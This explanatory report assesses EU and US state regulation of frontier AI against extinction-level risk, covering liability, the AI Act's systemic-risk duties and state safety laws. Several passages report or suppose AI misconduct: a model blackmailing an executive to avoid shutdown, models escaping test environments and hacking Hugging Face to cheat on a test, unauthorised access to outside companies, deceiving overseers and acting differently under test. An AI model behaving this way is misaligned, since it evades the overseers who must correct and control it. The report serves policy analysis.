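# EU and US regulation of AI, extinction-level risk, and AI company leaders' calls for regulation

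## Extinction-level risk and the ways a rule can act on it

AI regulation consists of the laws and official policies that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with familiar harms, such as biased hiring software or fake images. A newer part covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write software, carry out research and operate a computer with little supervision. Lawmakers often identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

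The heads of three leading developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, say that advanced AI systems could escape human control, and in 2026 each published proposals for regulating them. The European Union already imposes binding duties on the developers of the most capable models. Several US states require safety plans and incident reports, while the US federal government relies on executive orders and voluntary agreements. Judging whether any of these measures or proposals could prevent human extinction first requires understanding how that risk differs from other large harms.

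### Extinction, catastrophe and systemic risk

An extinction-level risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. For example, an AI system might escape its developer's control, copy itself onto computers around the world and defeat every attempt to shut it down. That would count as extinction-level even if many people survived.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large but survivable harm, and some laws define it by a number of deaths or an amount of damage. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars, and *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses that figure as a reference point for the harm an AI-assisted attack with a virus might cause.

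Systemic risk is the EU's term. The AI Act's list of definitions, the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A risk is systemic when it arises from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable damage to such things as public health and security that can spread at scale. If thousands of banks and hospitals built on one model, and criminals found a flaw in it that let them into all of those organisations at once, that would be a systemic risk but not an extinction risk. The term is broad enough to include extinction, so a company could work hard on systemic risk and spend very little of that effort on preventing extinction.

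A catastrophe leaves survivors who can learn from it, while extinction does not. After a plane crash, investigators recover the wreckage, courts compensate the families and regulators rewrite the rules. Much of modern safety law developed this way. Amodei made a similar distinction in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He compared current models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which can kill large numbers of people if their makers are careless. He wrote that later systems may be closer to the raw material of a nuclear bomb, in which case they would endanger humanity as a whole and might need harsher rules than he was then proposing.

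### How AI could bring it about

Company leaders and researchers mostly cite three routes to extinction. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. This worry stems from misalignment, the gap between how a system behaves and what its makers intended. Developers train models instead of writing them line by line, so they cannot simply read the code to see what a model will do in a new situation. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* recounted Anthropic's disclosure that its model Claude, in a test, blackmailed an executive over a supposed affair to avoid being shut down. The test shows that a model can act against the people in charge of it, but it is little evidence of whether a model could overcome them outside a test.

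Engineered pandemics are another route to extinction. In the essay Axios reported on, Amodei wrote that biology worried him most and that he saw a serious risk of an attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". In June he added that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in this area. Millions of deaths would be a catastrophe in the sense above, but extinction would require one or more pathogens to reach practically everyone, including remote communities, which is much harder.

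Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models that then do the same, would speed up both dangers. By January 2026 AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming behind Anthropic's products, according to Axios. Programming is only part of research, but if AI did the rest too, progress that now takes years might take months, and safety tests on one model would reveal little about the next.

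Estimates of the overall odds vary widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the probability of an extinction-level event at 5 per cent and a tenth of respondents put it at 25 per cent or more. Amodei's own estimate is between 10 and 25 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the probability above 50 per cent. More recently, Amodei wrote in the June essay that biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks already visible, and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". The computer scientist Yann LeCun, by contrast, argues that superintelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves, and so no motive to fight their makers. Many researchers reply that a machine would have a motive even without such a desire, because being switched off would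 stop it from reaching its goal, whatever that goal was.

These numbers are estimates, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction against past cases. But lawmakers do not need to decide which estimate is right. Even a probability fifty times lower than the survey's median would be 1 in 1,000, and few governments would knowingly let a private company expose the whole population to that risk.

The company heads have publicly accepted that AI poses a risk of extinction. On 30 May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google.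 A forum post from the time, *Statement on AI Extinction*, notes that no Meta executives did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says the organisers verified signatures by email or personal contact. The statement contains no law, limit or deadline, and leaves open what anyone should have to do about the risk.

### Where a rule can take hold

A rule can act at five points in a model's life, and the later it acts, the more may already have gone wrong.

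| Point | What a rule can require | What may already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A licence, or a limit on computing power | Nothing, but officials must judge a model that does not exist yet |
| During training | Tests at set intervals, and a pause if the results are bad | The developer has spent heavily and wants to finish |
| Internal use | Tests and containment before staff put the model to work | The model exists, so thieves can steal it |
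| Release | Outside approval before customers or the public get access | The model may have spent months helping to design its successor |
| After release | Incident reports, withdrawal, damages | People have come to harm, and published weights are beyond recall |

Product law usually focuses on the moment of sale. This makes sense for aircraft, since a plane in a hangar endangers very few people. A frontier model, however, can write code, use networks and do research while still on its developer's own computers. Whether a rule covers internal use, meaning a developer's own use of an unreleased model, is therefore a separate question from whether it covers sale.

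Disclosure rules are the lightest available tool. They require companies to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents, but let each company decide how to act on what it finds. Amodei says Anthropic backed disclosure laws in 2025 because it was still unclear what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have added paperwork while missing the risks that mattered. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to go further than disclosure.

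Testing produces evidence that does not depend wholly on the developer's word, as long as someone else runs or checks the tests. Licensing bars the developer from proceeding until an authority agrees. Aviation works this way, and Amodei takes the US Federal Aviation Administration as his model. But a licence is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and an authority that must decide quickly on a technology it barely understands can approve a dangerous system or block a safe one.

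A cap forbids training, or capability, above a set level. If officials set the cap in FLOP, they don't have to assess the particular model, which makes the rule easier to enforce but also cruder. Friedman warns that a fixed size threshold may soon become ineffective as new designs reach dangerous capabilities at smaller scale. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) distrusts detailed regulation in general but concedes that no set of rules short of a global ban on models beyond some level of capability would guarantee safety.

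Weil's preferred tool is liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused. The argument starts from a market failure in which developers create risks that other people bear. If developers had to pay for the harm, they would look for safety measures themselves, including ones that no rulebook contains yet, and officials would not have to know in advance which ones work. This is a good argument for most products.

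### Why penalties after the event fail here

Liability fails as a deterrent when the harm is larger than anything the company could pay. Lawyers call a party in that position judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1986) observes that someone with 30,000 dollars will treat an accident that creates a liability of 100,000 dollars exactly like one that creates a liability of 30,000, because either would take everything they have. For the same reason, an electric utility with assets of 100 million dollars may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions.

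In the model behind this, a company spends x on care. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and causes a loss L. Society does best if the company minimises x + p(x)L. But a company that cares only about its average return, and whose assets y are smaller than L, will minimise x + p(x)y. It stops adding safety measures once another dollar of care would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar. The remaining loss, L − y, falls on other people, so the company leaves it out of its calculation.

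Suppose a company worth 1.75 trillion dollars runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of killing 8 billion people, and each life is valued at 10 million dollars. The company's value is roughly Anthropic's at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The odds are hypothetical and describe no actual company.

| Illustrative quantity | Calculation | Result |
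|---|---|---|
| Harm if everyone dies | 8 billion × $10 million | $80 quadrillion |
| Expected harm to the public | $80 quadrillion ÷ 1,000 | $80 trillion |
| Most that the company can lose | Its whole market value | $1.75 trillion |
| Company's expected loss | $1.75 trillion ÷ 1,000 | $1.75 billion |

The public's expected loss is about 46,000 times the company's. If a safety programme cost $10 billion and removed the risk entirely, the public would gain 8,000 times the price. A company that looked only at its own expected loss would turn the programme down, because it would cost almost six times what the company saved.

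The result hardly depends on the value assigned to a life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives 14.2 million dollars, which would widen the gap. Poorer countries would use lower figures, but the company's whole value would cover the harm only if a life were worth about 219 dollars. Even the 1.75 billion overstates the legal deterrent, because after extinction no court would be left to make the award and no one would be left to claim it.

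The company's owners and staff would die too, which probably makes them somewhat more cautious. But each of them would lose only one of the 8 billion lives at stake, and a leader who expects rivals to continue anyway may think that holding back would do little to reduce the risk. Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, said of humanoid robots and AI that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather take part than watch. Friedman quotes the remark as an unusually frank description of the race.

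The proposed fixes to liability would help more with catastrophes than with extinction. Governments could make insurance compulsory, but no insurer could pay the 80 quadrillion dollar loss in the illustration. Shavell also shows that full cover can make matters worse, because a client whose insurer cannot observe how careful it is has no financial reason left to be careful. Friedman would make all frontier companies jointly liable for whatever the responsible one cannot pay. That pool might be large. Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, SpaceX and Anthropic were together worth about 16 trillion dollars, at the values that ABC News gives. That sum matches the estimated US cost of the coronavirus pandemic, but it would cover only about 0.02 per cent of the loss in the illustration.

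Weil's answer is to charge companies for near misses. In his example, an AI system deceives people into joining a risky drug trial and hides this from its overseers, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. The company therefore pays for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, when a court can still collect damages.

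Weil acknowledges that the scheme needs warning shots, small failures that reveal the larger danger, and that courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. To cover the risk of extinction, the jury in the illustration would have to award 80 trillion dollars, and the company would again be judgment-proof. It could pay in full only if the chance of extinction were below roughly 1 in 46,000.

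This leaves rules that apply beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) lists four factors that should decide between liability and prior regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or sue, which favours prior regulation. However, developers understand their models better than officials do, and that favours liability. Criminal penalties can still help if they punish conduct, such as skipping a required test, because prosecutors can then act before anyone has died.

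### Six conditions for a regime that could prevent extinction

The following conditions are this reference's own standard. They follow from the argument so far, and no legislature or company has adopted them as a set.

- Scope: the regime covers unreleased models. A model can escape control, or help to build a more dangerous one, without ever reaching a customer.
- Timing: it acts before the harm, because nothing can be put right afterwards.
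- Measurement: somebody can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. To act early is to act on a prediction, and a bad test either stops harmless models or passes lethal ones. Amodei reports that with a fixed list of requirements, 95 per cent of a company's compliance effort may go to items that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list.
- Power to stop: an authority can halt training, use or release. The illustration shows why a company's own cost-benefit sum will not reliably do it.
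- Reach: the regime binds foreign developers and those who publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Extinction would not spare the countries with good laws, so a single uncovered developer may be enough.
- Durability: it survives elections and commercial pressure. A 1-in-1,000 risk that companies run fifty times adds up to nearly 5 per cent. Amodei put the money to be made from AI at trillions of dollars a year, in the essay that Axios reported, and called it a prize so glittering that civilisation may struggle to impose any restraint at all.

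The conditions depend on one another. The power to stop a project is of little use to an authority that cannot measure danger, and even a perfect domestic regime may only move the work abroad. A regime that delays or deters some dangerous projects still lowers the risk of extinction. The six conditions also don't account for the harm a regime might do. A regime could meet them all and still not be worth adopting if it blocked valuable medicines or gave a government powers that it later abused. Protection against catastrophes short of extinction may also make a regime well worth having even if it fails most of the conditions.

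### Two test cases

Two hypothetical cases make the conditions easier to apply to actual laws and proposals.

In case A, a company trains a very capable model and never releases it. Staff use it to design its successor. The company's tests suggest the model hides some of its behaviour, for instance by acting more cautiously when it appears to recognise a test, but the evidence is ambiguous and the engineers disagree. There are no customers, no victims and no product on the market. A competitor is thought to be a few months behind, and each week of delay is expensive.

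In case B, a developer with no office, staff or assets in the EU or the United States publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Within hours, people in many countries have copies. Some remove the safeguards, and neither the developer nor any government can then withdraw the model or see who is running it.

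## The EU model: binding duties on the most capable models

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), formally Regulation 2024/1689, contains two sets of rules. The longer set governs particular uses of AI. Software that screens job applicants, marks exams or scores borrowers counts as "high-risk", and its makers must document it, test it and allow for human supervision. The other, much shorter set governs general-purpose AI models, whatever people use them for, and places its heaviest duties on providers of models "with systemic risk".

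Only those heaviest duties bear on extinction, because a model could escape its developer's control or help someone design a pathogen without ever being used to screen job applications. The difference became more important in July 2026, when the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those inside regulated products to August 2028. The amendment also banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people who have not consented. None of these changes loosened the duties on models with systemic risk, and enforcement of those duties began as planned on 2 August 2026.

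### Which models the Act covers

Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. A danger that an older, weaker model also poses is not systemic in the Act's sense, however serious it is. The definition does not mention extinction, but recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists risks from chemical and biological weapons, problems of human control, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

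Officials cannot test every model for frontier capabilities, so Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. Engineers estimate a model's training FLOP by multiplying the number of parameters (the numbers it adjusts during training) by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters passes the threshold after about 17 trillion fragments. Ten thousand chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach it in 29 days.

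Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Companies book computing power well in advance, so they can give notice before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. This partly addresses Friedman's worry about dangerous models that need little computing power, though it depends on someone identifying those models.

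The threshold may also cover too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's detailed guidance assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. A small office might then spend much of its time on models far from the frontier. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and the chairs urged it to consider doing so.

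### From four duties to a working procedure

Article 55 sets out what developers of these models must do:

- test the model by current methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from its development, sale or use
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against theft and attack.

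These duties are binding but too general for an engineer to know which tests to run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. The part on systemic risk is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that signs can use it to show that it meets its legal duties. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

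A signatory writes a framework describing how it manages risk, then applies a four-step procedure to each model. The first step is to identify the risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, every signatory must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. The Code lists deception and self-replication as possible sources of loss of control.

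The company next analyses each risk, using tests and other evidence to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and starts again.

Signatories must complete the full procedure at least once before a model goes on the market. Under the Code, they also run "lighter-touch" tests earlier in development, at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training. A worrying result should lead to a fuller assessment. But a developer could still use a model internally for months after running only the lighter tests.

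### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Each company decides for itself whether a model's risk is acceptable. In its framework, it must define tiers of risk, explain what safeguards each tier calls for, and justify its criteria for accepting or rejecting a risk. One tier might begin, for example, where a model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Under the Code, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This rule is demanding on paper because it covers development as well as sale.

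However, the Code sets no numerical limit on the risk of human extinction that a company may accept. Aviation regulators, by contrast, expect the makers of large aircraft to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion flight hours. A company that accepted the 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction from the earlier illustration would not breach any numerical limit under the Code, although the Commission could reject its reasoning. The company also does not need permission to proceed. Its framework only has to describe whether and how input from governments affects that decision.

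The drafters had some reason to leave the criteria open. Nobody can yet calculate the probability that a given model will escape control, so a legal limit of one in a million would invite made-up numbers. But this lets each company choose its own criteria, even though it would bear only a tiny part of the loss.

The European Commission (2025) published its first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the part most relevant to this report. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the list.

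### What the AI Office can do

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, using its own staff or outside experts, if the documents do not show whether the developer has complied or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The developer must provide access, which can include source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedural rules for evaluations and fines, which took effect on 10 August 2026.

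Article 93 contains the Commission's strongest powers. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a company that ignores one can be fined.

Article 101 caps that fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 50 billion euros could be fined up to 1.5 billion. Unlike damages, the fine can apply before the model has harmed anyone, for instance if a company refuses access to it or gives false information. The fine may still be too small to deter a company that thinks a few months' lead is worth more than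 3 per cent of a year's revenue.

The Office's small staff is a more immediate limit. The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people when the Office's powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gave a similar figure for staff working on AI safety. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which enforces no regulation but had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly and paying well above normal government rates.

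### The first months of enforcement

The Office gained its powers during a series of escapes by AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. As Stan recounts, they exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

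These incidents resemble the early stages of an extinction-level event closely enough to test the regime, though they did not themselves threaten extinction. The reporting duty worked poorly. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had also failed to file a required report about an escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, because a regulator that hears of one months later cannot help contain it.

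On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could matter a great deal for models that only a company's own staff have seen.

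In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control and recursive self-improvement. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Among other things, it wants to know whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

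The coverage up to early December reports no fines, restrictions or recalls. Four months is a short time for a new regulator to gather evidence that will stand up in court. But if AI speeds up its own development, a regulator that takes months to gather documents could fall behind. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said information requests were a necessary first step but would not be enough to enforce the Act.

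### Whether an unreleased model is covered

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. If the Act does not cover a model during such a period, staff may be using the model to build its successor before the Act's duties apply.

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to AI systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. A model is the trained network, while a system adds the software and permissions that let people use it. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's "own use in the Union". An internal coding assistant could therefore meet that definition if engineers in Paris or Dublin use it, even if the company doesn't sell it.

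Pistillo uses recital 97 to connect the two. Under that recital, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model also counts as placed on the market. Frontier companies almost always do this, since a bare model is of little use to their staff. On this reading, internal use brings both the system and the model under the Act. Otherwise, the Act would oddly cover a narrow internal tool but not a far more dangerous general-purpose model.

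The same recital weakens the argument. It exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines likewise count internal use as market placement when the process is essential to such a product or service. A regulator could reasonably say that designing the next model is "essential" to selling it, because the successor is the company's future product. The company could answer that no customer depends on the current model and that its engineers could do the work without it.

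The Act may also fail to cover a model whose users all work in California, since this might not count as "own use in the Union". But it does cover foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, so sending the model's research results to a European office might bring the model under the Act. A company could avoid that by keeping the results outside the EU.

The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. This view is easiest to defend for a model that the company eventually sells, because Article 55 covers risks from development as well as use. It is harder to apply to a model that the company never releases. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation and says there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models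 still in testing. Pistillo favours coverage but also concludes that the question remains open. The text gives the Commission a respectable case, but a regime meant to prevent extinction should not depend on whether that case succeeds.

### Research, testing and military use

Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. A laboratory could try to claim this exclusion for an AI that designs other AIs, but Pistillo argues that the claim should fail, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. Pistillo bases the boundary on EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as controlled work with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Training a small model to deceive so that researchers can study deception would probably qualify, but using a model to make training chips run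 more efficiently would not. Research into new training methods falls between the two, because it may begin as science and end up in the next product.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Constantin reports that lawyers cite this exemption to argue that the summer's escapes fall outside the Act. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. A model that breaks out of a sealed test fits that definition poorly. The wording therefore allows the argument that a developer faces more duties for a planned trial than for an escape, which would be perverse. The Commission's position is stronger if the model was already on sale when it escaped.

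Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers an ordinary commercial model that an army also buys, but not a version built only for a defence ministry, even if that version is more capable than anything on sale. The article refers to systems, not models, so the Commission might still claim authority over a shared underlying model. EU governments would probably resist, since they have long guarded their control of national security. The Act would barely apply to a frontier project that a state took over and ran in secret.

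### Case A under EU law

Suppose the company in case A is Californian, sells earlier models in Europe and has signed the Code. If it plans to sell the new model there too, it must notify the Commission and run at least the lighter tests during development. If it never intends to release the model, it can argue that it has not placed the model on the market and so has no duties for it.

If the argument fails, the Code favours caution because the evidence is so ambiguous, and the company should stop using the model unless it finds the risk acceptable. But the company makes that finding itself, under criteria it wrote, while a competitor is close to catching up.

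The Office could intervene if a notification or a whistleblower alerted it. It could demand the test results and send experts to examine the model, and it might then require safeguards. Its power to restrict, withdraw or recall would achieve little, because those measures take a model off the European market and this one was never on it. The company's older models would stay on sale unless the Office found fault with them too. That leaves the threat of a fine, which would probably slow a cautious company down. A determined company could continue, contest the Commission's authority in court and finish the successor before the judges ruled.

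### Case B under EU law

The Act clearly applies to the developer in case B. The Act's obligations do not depend on where a company is based, and the Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the EU market. Publishers of open models are exempt from some obligations unless their models carry systemic risk. The developer should therefore have assessed the model and appointed an EU representative before publishing it.

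If the developer ignores these requirements, the Commission can fine it but cannot collect the money. The Commission can also request a recall, but nobody can carry one out, because the files would continue to circulate elsewhere even if European companies stopped offering the model and a cooperative website removed its copy.

People who remove the safeguards may not count as developers. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model generally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computing power used for the original, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The Act could therefore prevent case B only by deterring the original developer from publishing, and in this case that developer has nothing to lose in Europe.

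### How much the regime is worth

One argument for the EU approach is that it is legally binding. A company cannot drop the Article 55 duties when a rival pulls ahead, as it could drop a voluntary promise. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can demand evidence and evaluate a model even before its release. It can also bar a dangerous model from a market of about 450 million people. Few global companies would readily give up that market, and a developer that has built a safety process for Europe may find it simpler to use the same process everywhere. The Code's chairs called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Benifei thinks the legal powers are sufficient and that the Office mainly needs money, expertise and political backing.

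More staff would help regulators deal with models on sale, but would not settle who decides that a risk is acceptable or extend regulators' power from the market to laboratories. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin regards market restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools, but warns that a company can announce that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggests that regulators state in advance what they may require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has solved a safety problem. Such a cutoff would help in case A because it acts on the model where it is running.

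The EU's leverage is also limited because the most capable models are developed elsewhere. The chairs gave three examples of models that the duties would cover, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three companies are American, and the Commission cannot seal data centres in the United States. If it imposed a burdensome restriction, the developer could release the model everywhere else, and Europeans would face the same risk of extinction without having the product. The duties still have some force because most large developers want European customers, but the regime works best on companies that are willing to cooperate.

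| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Uncertain | Good arguments bring internal use under the Act, but exceptions for internal processes, research and defence leave room to escape |
| Timing | Partly met | Duties can begin during training, though the full assessment may wait until just before sale |
| Measurement | Partly met | Outside experts can examine a model, but the company chooses most of the tests and the Office has few people to check them |
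| Power to stop | Partly met | The Commission can block sale in the EU but has no clear power to halt training or internal use abroad |
| Reach | Mostly unmet | Foreign developers are covered on paper, but the EU cannot compel those without European business or retrieve published weights |
| Durability | Mostly met so far | Repeal needs new EU legislation, and the systemic-risk duties came through the 2026 amendments, but weak enforcement could hollow them out |

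Legislators could close some of these gaps fairly easily. They could add one sentence to Article 2 to cover internal use of any model above the threshold, and another to let the Commission suspend such use while it investigates. They could also require an outside body to approve a company's criteria for acceptable risk. But no EU amendment can bind a developer that stays out of Europe. Binding those developers would take the cooperation of the countries where they, their chips and their data centres are.

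## US state laws: published safety plans and incident reports

Most of the leading AI developers are American, but Congress has passed no law aimed at their most capable models. The only binding US statutes written for these frontier models are state laws. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). All three require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They don't require developers to show that a model is safe before training, using or selling it.

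So far only California's law is in force. New York's governor signed the original bill and then negotiated a replacement, which became law in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but companies have until 2028 to publish a plan and hire an auditor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

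### Which developers and which harms

The texts of *SB 53* (2025), the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their definitions, often word for word. They are available from GovBuddy, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly, respectively.

A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would need more than nine months to train one. Most duties apply only to "large" developers of these models, those with revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. A start-up with an equally powerful model only has to give a basic notice when it releases the model and report serious incidents, and only large developers can be fined for failing to report incidents. California's legislature acknowledged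 in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

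- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers engineered pandemics and loss of control, but the duties are the same whether a risk could kill 51 people or everyone. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which could exempt much of a secret military project.

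### What companies must publish and report

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Safety plan, and a report with each new model | Same, with the plan "in detail" | Same, plus the results of a yearly outside audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
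| Internal use | Plan must cover it; risk summaries go to the state, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff | No provision | Protection for safety staff |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plan and audit from January 2028 |

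New York and Illinois have nothing to enforce yet. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and must produce its first anonymised summary of them in 2027. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders will learn little about individual incidents.

The state laws are clearer than the EU's AI Act on companies' internal use of their own models. A large developer's plan, which the laws call a "frontier AI framework", must explain how the company manages the risks of this use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews those risks before using a model extensively in-house. California lets the company choose any other reasonable schedule for its risk summaries, while New York and Illinois require the state to agree to the change.

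The definition of a reportable incident is much narrower. It mostly covers harm that has already happened, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control that injures someone. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get past controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A reporting rule with this definition gives poor warning of worse escapes, because companies may not have had to report those of summer 2026. OpenAI's models clearly evaded control when they hacked Hugging Face. But unless somebody was hurt, OpenAI would have had to report the hack to California only if the models had deceived the company in the sense above, or if the hack counted as harm from a catastrophic risk.

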